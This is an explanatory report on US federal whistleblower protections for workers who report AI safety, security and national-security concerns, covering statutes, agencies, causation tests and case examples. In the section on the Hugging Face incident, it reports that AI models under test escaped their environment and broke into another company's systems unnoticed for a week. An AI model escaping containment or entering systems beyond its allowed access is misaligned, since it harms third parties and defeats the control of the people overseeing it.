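# Whistleblower protection for reporting AI safety and national-security concerns to US federal agencies

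## How federal whistleblower protection works

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone with the power to act on it. Most employment in the United States is at will, so an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason unless a law forbids it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for certain reports. This punishment, called retaliation, can include dismissal, demotion, threats, a pay cut or blacklisting, which means warning other firms not to hire the person.

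Congress has passed dozens of whistleblower protection laws, but none now in force was written for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An engineer at such a company who tells a federal agency that a model is dangerous, or that thieves could easily copy it, has to look for protection in a law that Congress wrote for another subject, such as railways or accounting fraud. Such a law sometimes applies, depending on what the engineer reports, which agency receives the report and who the employer is.

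### Channel, protection and award

The term whistleblowing covers reporting channels, protections and award programmes, but one does not necessarily come with the others. A reporting channel is an office or web form through which an agency accepts reports. A protection is a law that forbids retaliation and gives the worker some remedy for it. An award programme pays the person who made the report a share of the money the government recovers.

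The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared four agencies on these points in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). The table shows the main differences.

| Agency | Reports it accepts | Who can act on retaliation | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Violations of securities law | The SEC can penalise the employer; the worker can sue | 10 to 30% of the money collected, where sanctions exceed $1 million |
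| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Violations of tax law | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Generally 15 to 30% of the money collected, where more than $2 million is in dispute |
| OSHA, the workplace-safety agency | Workplace hazards | OSHA | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Fraud, scams, anticompetitive conduct | Usually nobody | None |

The FTC invites tips and accepts anonymous ones, but no statute lets it protect the people who send them from retaliation, and OSHA has no authority to take up retaliation complaints over reports to the FTC. Criminal antitrust offences are an exception, because a separate law forbids retaliation for reporting them. Otherwise, a worker fired for sending the FTC an accurate report would have no federal claim unless another statute covered the same facts. All four agencies told GAO that they offer some form of confidentiality,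 but that they may have to reveal a whistleblower's name once a case reaches a court or tribunal.

Financial awards are similarly separate from job protection. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Between 2011 and November 2024, it brought five enforcement actions over retaliation. SEC officials told GAO that they cannot reverse a dismissal, so a worker who wants the job back has to pursue the employer personally. An award also depends on the government collecting money, so a whistleblower whose report averts a disaster but leads to no fine receives nothing.

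A report of wrongdoing and a complaint about retaliation are separate filings, and they may go to different agencies. OSHA's investigations manual gives the example of a roofer who reports a lack of fall protection and whose employer then suspends her. Both of her filings go to OSHA, but OSHA considers only the one about the suspension a "whistleblower complaint." A worker who reports tax fraud, however, files the report with the IRS and the retaliation complaint with OSHA, and confidentiality rules bar the IRS from confirming to OSHA that it received the report. In every annual report since fiscal year 2021, the IRS has asked Congress to change this.

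### Many statutes for private workers, one general law for federal employees

"There is no overall background federal whistleblower protection law", Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says in *A Right to Warn*, a podcast by Rozenshtein, Bullock and Patja (2025). Congress has instead protected private-sector workers one industry, or one kind of wrongdoing, at a time. OSHA investigates retaliation complaints under 25 statutes, according to its *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025), and other statutes fall outside its remit. An older survey by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, reviewed forty federal laws, eleven of them enacted after 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Survey of Federal Whistleblower Laws, and More from CRS*. Any total is approximate, and the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of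 Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, last updated in January 2026, warns that its searches may have missed some statutes.

OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) shows how specific these laws are. One protects people who report asbestos in schools, and another protects those who report unsafe shipping containers. In the nuclear industry, the Energy Reorganization Act covers companies with a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, their contractors, and certain contractors of the Department of Energy. A 2012 transport law covers carmakers, their parts suppliers and dealerships. Coverage under statutes of this type depends on the employer's line of business, and none of them lists training AI models.

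Other statutes depend on the type of wrongdoing reported and cover nearly all kinds of employers. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects private-sector workers who report workplace hazards, and the Clean Air Act protects those who report unlawful emissions. Both apply to AI companies. A data centre technician can therefore invoke a federal statute after reporting illegal exhaust from backup generators, but may have none to invoke after reporting that an AI model can help someone plan an attack.

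Federal employees are better placed because a single law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, covers most of them whatever their agency does. The act built on protections from 1978, and Congress widened it in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that it covers most civil servants in the executive branch, applicants for those jobs and former employees. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates their complaints, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can order a remedy. The act excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, as well as officials in policy-making posts and employees of government contractors. Many people in these groups are covered by separate laws, which differ from one another.

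### Five questions that decide a case

Under every statute, protection depends on the same five things: whether the law covers the worker and the employer, whether it covers the kind of information reported, whether the report went to a recipient the law recognises, whether the worker reasonably believed the information, and whether the punishment was closely enough connected to the report. A report that meets the requirements for content, recipient and author is a protected disclosure, and an employer may not lawfully punish a worker for making it.

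Federal whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main law on corporate fraud reports, applies to companies with publicly traded securities and to their contractors and subcontractors. The criminal antitrust law protects contractors and agents as well as employees. Other laws protect only an "employee", a term that may not cover a freelance tester or an outside evaluator.

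Most private-sector statutes protect only reports of suspected violations of particular rules. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules and fraud against shareholders. A few laws also protect reports of danger, even if nobody has broken a law. They cover railway workers who report a "hazardous safety or security condition" and federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Federal employees may also report violations of any law, rule or regulation, as well as gross mismanagement, gross waste and abuse of authority.

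Whether a report is protected depends partly on who receives it. GAO notes that whistleblower laws generally protect reports to government authorities but not to the press or the public. Many also protect reports to a supervisor. The anti-money-laundering statute, for example, covers reports to the Treasury Secretary, the Attorney General, federal regulators and law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. However, OSHA relies on a 1982 court decision to treat talking to the media about an unsafe workplace as protected in some circumstances. The Whistleblower Protection Act goes much further and protects disclosures to any audience, including newspapers, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. In *Department of Homeland Security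 v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation is not enough to remove this protection. Even when a prohibition applies, the employee may still go to the Special Counsel or an inspector general, the internal watchdog of an agency.

### Reasonable belief and contributing factor

The roofer from OSHA's manual, with some invented details, can illustrate the remaining two questions. Suppose she misreads the rule on fall protection and thinks it requires guard rails on this roof, when the site is lawful. She is still protected if her mistake was reasonable. For federal employees, the Congressional Research Service describes the test as whether "a disinterested observer" with the facts the employee knew, or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. OSHA likewise looks for a reasonable belief held in good faith. The roofer's case would be much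 weaker if the foreman had shown her an inspector's letter explaining why the rule did not apply.

A worker can meet the test without proof, even if mistaken, and before any violation has happened. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect mere disagreement over policy or complaints about trivial violations, however sincere. One statute enforced by OSHA is stricter in one respect, because it protects a truck driver who refuses a trip on the ground that it would break a safety regulation only if the trip would actually have broken it.

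Suppose the roofer has been late three times this month. Two days after OSHA calls the firm about her report, her manager suspends her and cites the lateness. Her case falls under Section 11(c), which requires but-for causation, the strictest test. She must show that the firm would not have suspended her without the report. The report need not be the only reason or even the main one, but she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

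If she instead repaired bridges for a railway company and reported the same missing fall protection, the Federal Railroad Safety Act would apply. She would have to show that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played any part in the decision to suspend her. Evidence that the manager knew of the report and acted two days later may be enough. The railway would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have suspended her anyway, which is a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, she wins. Both versions of the case depend on what the employer would have done without the report, but under the contributing-factor test the employer bears most of the risk if that remains uncertain.

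Sixteen of OSHA's 25 statutes use the contributing-factor test, and so does the Whistleblower Protection Act. Three use the but-for test, including section 11(c), the one that applies most widely. The other six, all environmental laws, require that the report was a motivating factor, a standard between the two. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Supreme Court held that a worker who must prove a contributing factor need not also prove that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent".

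### Why AI workers are a hard case

Most of these statutes depend on an existing rule against what the worker reports, and in AI there is often no such rule. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that its new model can plan and carry out crippling cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and they doubt that an employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency would have any legal recourse. The reasonable-belief test helps somewhat, since she need not be right about the law, but she must still connect what she saw to a violation that some statute covers. The misleading public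 statements would probably give her a stronger claim than the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the company is publicly traded, those statements might bring in Sarbanes-Oxley, which can protect workers on AI products who report securities or shareholder fraud (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of some dangers directly.

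Workers who report AI dangers may also have to disclose confidential information. The proof that a model is dangerous is usually in confidential test results, and a report on weak security may have to describe the secrets at risk. Companies also use contracts to keep staff quiet. In 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign sweeping non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. Federal trade-secret law has an exception for whistleblowers, but it covers only reports of suspected violations of law, as Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss. A worker who reports a lawful danger, and who already has the least protection against dismissal, therefore also has the weakest defense if the company accuses her of disclosing its secrets.

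## Deciding whether an AI concern involves a federal violation

Because most statutes for private-sector workers protect only reports of violations, a worker who is worried about an AI system first has to find out whether a federal rule forbids what she has seen. The answer often depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous the system is, such as what the company told its customers or whether it holds a government contract. Six test cases cover most of the concerns she might have:

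- A developer guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so poorly that an outsider could copy them.
- A supplier diverts AI chips to a buyer barred under US export rules.
- A model under test enters another company's computer systems.
- A developer skips a safety test that it promised in its published safety framework.
- A contractor sells a federal agency a model that it knows to be defective.
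- Managers ignore a finding that a model helps people make biological weapons.

| Concern | Federal law possibly broken | Agency with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly guarded weights | None directly; the FTC Act, if the company misdescribed its security to customers | FTC |
| Diverted chips | Export Control Reform Act | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Department of Commerce; Justice Department |
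| Model enters another company's systems | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, if someone intended the access | FBI and Justice Department |
| Skipped safety test | None directly; the FTC Act or securities law, if the company misled customers or investors | FTC; SEC |
| Defective model sold to an agency | False Claims Act | Justice Department; the agency's inspector general |
| Ignored biological weapons finding | Usually none; the false-statements law, if the company lied to an agency about it | None over the danger itself; FBI over the lie |

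The law is clearest on the chips and the defective model, because Congress has long regulated exports and sales to the government. It covers the weights and the biological weapons finding much less fully. No federal law sets a general security standard for model weights. An outsider who steals them commits a crime, but the company that left them exposed usually does not. Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation acquire a biological weapon, but a developer that ignores a worrying test result has not knowingly helped anyone in particular.

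A danger that breaks no law may still involve a federal violation if the company has lied to the government about it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement on a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even if the speaker had no duty to tell the agency anything. A worker who reports only the biological weapons finding probably has no violation to point to. If she also knows that her company gave a federal testing office a summary denying any such finding, she has evidence of a possible federal crime. Before deciding that there is no violation, she should find out what the company has told the government about the danger.

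### Misleading claims about safety

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. According to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), this ban could apply to a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

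Suppose the developer with the poorly guarded weights tells its customers that only a dozen employees can access the weights, when several hundred can. That is a false statement of fact, and it might well matter to a customer who uploads sensitive data to the model. If the developer has made no claims about its security, the FTC would have to show that the weak security is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC has used this test against companies that left customers' personal data exposed, and a federal appeals court upheld its power to do so in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Stolen weights are a harder case because the theft first harms the developer, and consumers are harmed only if the thief later uses the model against them.

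Even a good case under Section 5 may not lead to a fine, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It normally obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Some of the experts interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) suggested that the FTC could treat unauthorised hacking by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developers, but it would probably need to write a specific rule before it could fine a first offender. Section 5 violations are also civil, not criminal, which limits the protection available to someone who reports them.

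### Broken frameworks and voluntary pledges

No federal statute requires a developer to publish or follow a safety framework, although California requires the largest developers to do both. Under federal law, a company that skips a test it promised in its own framework has broken an internal policy, which becomes a federal matter only if something else is involved, such as a false statement to customers, investors or an agency, or a government contract that required the test.

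The wording and the dates therefore matter. If the framework says the company "intends" to run the test, and the company drops the test and publishes a revised framework before the release, there is probably no deception. If the company skips the test but publishes a report saying it ran it, the claim is false and the FTC Act may apply. The case is harder if managers decide in March to abandon the test but leave the promise on the website until the model comes out in June. A worker could reasonably believe that this misleads customers, but the company would reply that few customers read the framework and fewer chose the product because of it.

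Pledges made to the government have the same weakness if no statute requires companies to keep them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. It should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

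The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but until Congress or an agency does, a company that ignores them violates no federal rule. This is true even of the promise about hacking, which is almost exactly the concern in the third test case.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

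*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Mascellino, Stan and Deutscher, 2026) does not mention whistleblowers in its account of the accord. The minimum standards are still to come, so a company could include a ban on retaliation in its own. However, the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is about monitoring models and keeping them out of systems they should not enter. Even if a company adopted a ban voluntarily, it would not give a dismissed worker a claim under federal whistleblower law.

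The Accord does give workers new people to report to. A board committee might qualify under a law such as Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects reports to people in the company who have authority to investigate misconduct. Whether an outside auditor would qualify is less clear. In either case, the worker would still need to report something the statute covers, and no statute lists a breach of the Accord.

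A false statement about a voluntary pledge may violate federal law even when breaking the pledge would not. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. By the same reasoning, a developer that falsely told customers it had hired an independent auditor might violate the FTC Act, even though no law required it to hire one.

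### Reporting to the FTC, CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

An agency with authority over a violation may be unable to protect the person who reports it. GAO found that the FTC generally cannot protect people who report violations to it. But Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of certain frauds to any "Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", which includes the FTC. A worker at a publicly traded company who reasonably believes that a misleading safety claim is also wire fraud or shareholder fraud could therefore report it to the FTC and still be protected under that law.

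The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, collects reports of cyberattacks and helps organisations defend against them. Congress has protected companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting incidents to CISA, to encourage them to share information. It has not given comparable protection to employees who go to CISA without their company's permission, so an employee fired for doing so would need to rely on another statute.

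No statute forbids retaliation against a private-sector worker simply because she reported to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. CAISI would seem the natural place to take a finding about a dangerous model. In May 2026 the administration announced that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. An executive order Trump signed soon afterwards formalised this kind of review, again as a voluntary collaboration (Fortune, 2026).

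CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot write binding rules, fine anyone or stop a release. Even if a worker has a good Sarbanes-Oxley claim, her employer could therefore argue that CAISI is neither a regulatory nor a law enforcement agency. She could reply that the relevant agency is the Department of Commerce, which enforces rules such as the export controls on chips. That argument is reasonable but appears untested, so she would be safer also sending the report to the SEC or the FBI.

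### Punishing an informant as a federal crime

Section 1513(e) of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly take harmful action against a person, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about an actual or possible federal offence. Harmful action includes interfering with someone's "lawful employment or livelihood". The maximum prison sentence is ten years. Congress added the provision in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it applies in all industries and to private as well as publicly traded companies. Because it protects "any person", it can cover a contractor or outside evaluator whom an employment statute would leave out.

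An offence under section 1513(e) means a crime, so the test cases divide differently than in the table. Wilfully sending chips to a barred buyer is a crime, and so is knowingly making a false claim for payment to a federal agency. Section 1513(e) could apply to a report to the FBI about either. Weak security around model weights is not a crime, and neither is a misleading safety claim that violates only the FTC Act. The skipped test might qualify if the company lied about it to obtain money, because that could be wire fraud. The biological weapons finding would qualify only if there were also an offence, such as a false statement to CAISI.

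The recipient also has to be a federal law enforcement officer. 18 U.S.C. 1515 defines this as a federal officer or employee, or someone acting for or advising the federal government, whom the law authorises to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, or to supervise such work. It also includes probation and pretrial services officers. FBI agents clearly qualify, as do agents who investigate export crimes for the Bureau of Industry and Security. A CISA analyst might qualify because CISA helps to prevent computer crime, but that argument is weak. A CAISI scientist who tests models almost certainly does not. Local police do not qualify unless they are acting for the federal government, for example on a joint task force, and members of Congress do not qualify.

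Section 1513(e) also requires the information to be "truthful" and, unlike most whistleblower statutes, has no reasonable-belief clause. Because it covers the "possible commission" of an offense, the employee can be wrong about whether a crime took place, but the facts she gives the officer should be accurate. She is better off describing what she saw, and when, than telling the FBI that her employer has broken the hacking law.

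Prosecutors rarely charge the offence. The few reported cases mostly involve people who threatened or harassed informants. An employer that dismisses a worker can usually give another reason, and prosecutors would have to prove retaliation beyond reasonable doubt despite it. The section gives the worker no private right to sue, and a conviction would not automatically return her job.

Workers have one indirect route to court, the federal racketeering law, which lets private people sue over a pattern of certain crimes, including retaliation against an informant. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed a former tax employee of the manufacturer S.C. Johnson to pursue such a claim after the company dismissed him for reporting alleged tax fraud. He later lost on other grounds. A worker bringing this kind of claim has to prove a pattern of related crimes, and a single dismissal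 is not enough. For most AI workers, section 1513(e) is therefore useful mainly as a warning in a lawyer's letter to the employer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Ten members of the House of Representatives later wrote that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for a week (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar incidents.

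The obvious law to consider is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. If a person had done what the models did, prosecutors would have a strong case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read something like an indictment containing a confession.

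The difficulty is proving intent, because the act's main offences require a person to access a computer knowingly or intentionally without authorisation. Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to show that the accused knew, at the time of access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, according to Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court that covers California has taken the compatible view that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, but the person using it might.

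Former Justice Department officials disagree about whether companies could be charged under current law when their AI agents hack autonomously. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, another former official, as saying it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the hacks. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department does have statutes it could use against a company that recklessly tested its agents.

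The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does mention recklessness, but this gives Zweiback's view limited support. One of the Act's offences covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor who relied on that offence would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI governance, offered Johnson a better argument for later incidents. The first company to have such an accident could say it did not know its models could do this, but after several similar breaches no developer can. The argument probably still falls short of what the Justice Department's policy requires, because knowing that a model might break into something is different from knowing the facts that make a particular access unauthorised. A company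 that had watched a model leave its test environment and let it continue would face much more legal risk.

The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, when Tucker wrote. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. On the public facts, a federal hacking charge over the July incident looks unlikely.

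State law may reach further. In September, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit relies on a California provision, in effect since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Even a win for the nonprofit would not make section 1513(e) apply, because a violation of California law is not a federal offence.

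### Who had to be told

OpenAI had no clear federal duty to tell anyone about the incident. Merken and Scarcella report that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. The incident caused harm, but existing disclosure duties depend on the kind of harm and who suffers it.

SEC rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The requirement did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face in July 2026 because both were privately held. It also mainly covers attacks on a company's own systems, so a public company whose model broke into someone else's systems would have to consider whether other disclosure rules applied.

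A 2022 federal law will also require certain critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Companies were still preparing for the detailed rules in September 2026. That duty, too, falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. In healthcare and finance, federal laws require some companies to report leaks of personal data, and all 50 states have data breach laws. These laws could have required Hugging Face to notify people if the intruders had reached their personal information, but they would not have required OpenAI to report that its test environment had failed.

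Booth reports that Hugging Face contacted local police anyway, before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the company reported the incident to law enforcement agencies. The House members argued in their letter that voluntary reporting by the industry is not enough.

The lack of a duty to report incidents also affects whistleblowers. If a company must report an incident, a worker can report its concealment as a violation, but without that duty, silence is usually lawful. Suppose a developer finds that its model has entered a third party's systems, fixes the test environment and tells nobody. An employee who then calls the FBI may have no violation to report beyond the doubtful hacking offence. If the company tells the FBI that nothing happened, she can report a possible crime under the false-statements law.

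### Whether the law would have protected an earlier warning

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the risk before July, believed it posed a substantial and specific danger to the public, and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected the employee. Federal law alone probably would not have.

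Suppose she told CISA in June that the test environment would not contain the model. No model had entered Hugging Face's systems yet. A worker can sometimes report a violation before it happens, but only if she reasonably believes one is coming, and this worker was predicting an accident. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers hazards to workers at their workplace, so it would not have applied. Sarbanes-Oxley would not have helped either, because OpenAI was not publicly traded and an insecure test environment is not fraud.

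She might have done slightly better by going to the FBI, whose agents are certainly law enforcement officers under section 1513(e). Her information would still have had to concern a possible federal crime, and an unintended break-in by a model probably isn't one. If OpenAI had been telling customers that its test environments were completely sealed, she could have reported a deceptive claim to the FTC, which could have acted against the company but could not have protected her from retaliation.

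The same warning would be easier to defend as a report of a possible crime if the test took place in December 2026. After several public incidents, she could tell the FBI that managers knew a model was likely to break out and ran the test anyway, although most of the former officials quoted above would doubt that doing so was a crime. If the company dismissed her, she would still depend on a prosecutor being willing to bring a rare charge.

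A federal employee at CAISI who noticed the same flaw while testing the same model would be much better protected. The Whistleblower Protection Act would let her report it to an inspector general as a substantial and specific danger to public safety, without having to identify any law that OpenAI had broken.

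## Reporting misleading safety claims to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The FTC can act on a misleading safety claim but usually cannot protect the worker who reports it. If the claim also misled investors, it may break securities law, and two federal statutes forbid retaliation against workers who report such violations. The worker needs a reasonable belief that the company misled investors about unsafe conduct, but the conduct itself need not be illegal.

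The central rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To decide whether a possible event is material, such as an accident caused by a model, courts weigh both its probability and its likely effect on the company. Complete silence does not usually break the rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), so a company that has told investors nothing about its safety tests has more freedom under the rule to skip them.

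In 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The federal appeals court that covers California allowed shareholders to sue over those reports in *In re Alphabet* (2021), because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors when it has already happened.

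The false statement can appear outside a financial report. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), a judge in New York let the SEC pursue a claim that a software company had overstated its password and access controls on a web page written for customers. The judge dismissed most of the SEC's other claims, and the agency dropped the case in November 2025.

### The skipped test

Suppose a publicly traded developer promises in its safety framework to check before each release whether the new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The testing team runs out of time, and managers release the model in June anyway. In August, the company states in its quarterly report that it tests every model under its framework before release. An engineer on the testing team knows the statement is untrue.

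The August statement is false, but slightly different wording could protect the company from liability, as it could under the FTC Act. If the report had said only that the company "aims" to test every model, the engineer would need reason to think that managers had already abandoned that aim. The statement may be true if the framework allows an equivalent evaluation and the company ran one. The original promise is also hard to challenge if the company meant to keep it when it published the framework. Most courts would find a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously too vague to treat as a statement of fact.

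The engineer is more likely to have trouble with materiality. The company will argue that investors care about revenue and that one missing test out of several dozen would not change anyone's view of the shares. Her best answer is what the company has told investors elsewhere. The missing test matters more if the prospectus warns that misuse of a model could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, or if banks and drug companies buy the model because of its safety record. It matters even more if the previous model nearly failed it.

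Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects her job even if she loses both arguments, as long as she reasonably believed the company broke one of the listed laws. OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces the list, which includes any SEC rule and several kinds of fraud. A company can break some SEC reporting rules through carelessness, so she need not accuse anyone of lying. Her position would be weak if she had never looked at what the company told investors, because she would know only that it had missed a test.

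### Telling managers that investors may be misled

A worker with a reasonable belief can still lose if she does not make clear what she is complaining about. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026) describes a case similar to that of the skipped test. Karl Wirth, a senior vice president at the software company Salesforce, worked on a customer data platform that the company planned to present as updating in "real time" at its September 2022 conference. For months he warned colleagues that the work was behind schedule. Two weeks before the conference, he told a marketing colleague that the product would not work in real time for another nine months. Salesforce dismissed him two days later.

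Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts accepted that a jury could find it reasonable for Wirth to believe that the announcement would defraud shareholders. The judge still ruled for Salesforce without a trial, because Wirth's messages looked like common employee complaints about deadlines and had not given the company enough reason to suspect that he was reporting fraud.

Marsha Kazarosian, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, told Berkman that a jury should have decided what Salesforce knew, given how quickly it fired Wirth. Her criticism has some merit because Wirth objected to a public announcement as well as a schedule. Other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge's ruling, but a worker would be unwise to count on a different outcome.

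The engineer could make the same mistake by writing, "We skipped the bio test and shipped anyway." Her manager might take that as a complaint about process. She would be safer writing, "We told investors in August that we test every model before release. We did not test this one, and I think that misleads shareholders." Royston Delaney, another lawyer Berkman interviewed, also advises workers to put their concerns in writing and explain how the company's actions might affect shareholders.

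Reporting secretly to the SEC may keep a whistleblower's name from her employer, but if the company later dismisses her, it can argue that it did not know about the report and so could not have retaliated for it.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Section 806 can protect the engineer even if she tells only her supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 separately bans retaliation in section 21F, which also created the SEC's award programme. This ban covers more employers but protects only people who report to the SEC.

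| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank, section 21F |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries, credit rating agencies, and contractors of any of these | Public and private employers |
| Subject of the report | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules; fraud against shareholders | Possible violations of securities law |
| Recipient | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
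| First step after retaliation | Complaint to OSHA | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Award | None | 10 to 30% of the money collected, where sanctions exceed $1 million |

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has done so. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, had told senior managers but not the SEC about suspected securities violations when the company dismissed him, so the act did not protect him. The Court added that a worker who reports both internally and to the SEC can be protected even if the employer punishes her only for the internal report.

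The order of the two reports therefore matters. If the engineer plans to confront her manager on Monday, she can keep both statutes available by sending the SEC a written report on Sunday. SEC rules cover violations that are about to happen, so she could write to the SEC before the company publishes its August report.

Dodd-Frank is especially useful to employees of private companies, which also sell securities when they raise money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which is still private, is seeking up to $20 billion from investors. If a private developer gave investors false information about its safety tests during such a fundraising round, an employee could report it to the SEC and rely on Dodd-Frank's protections. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's restrictive employment agreements.

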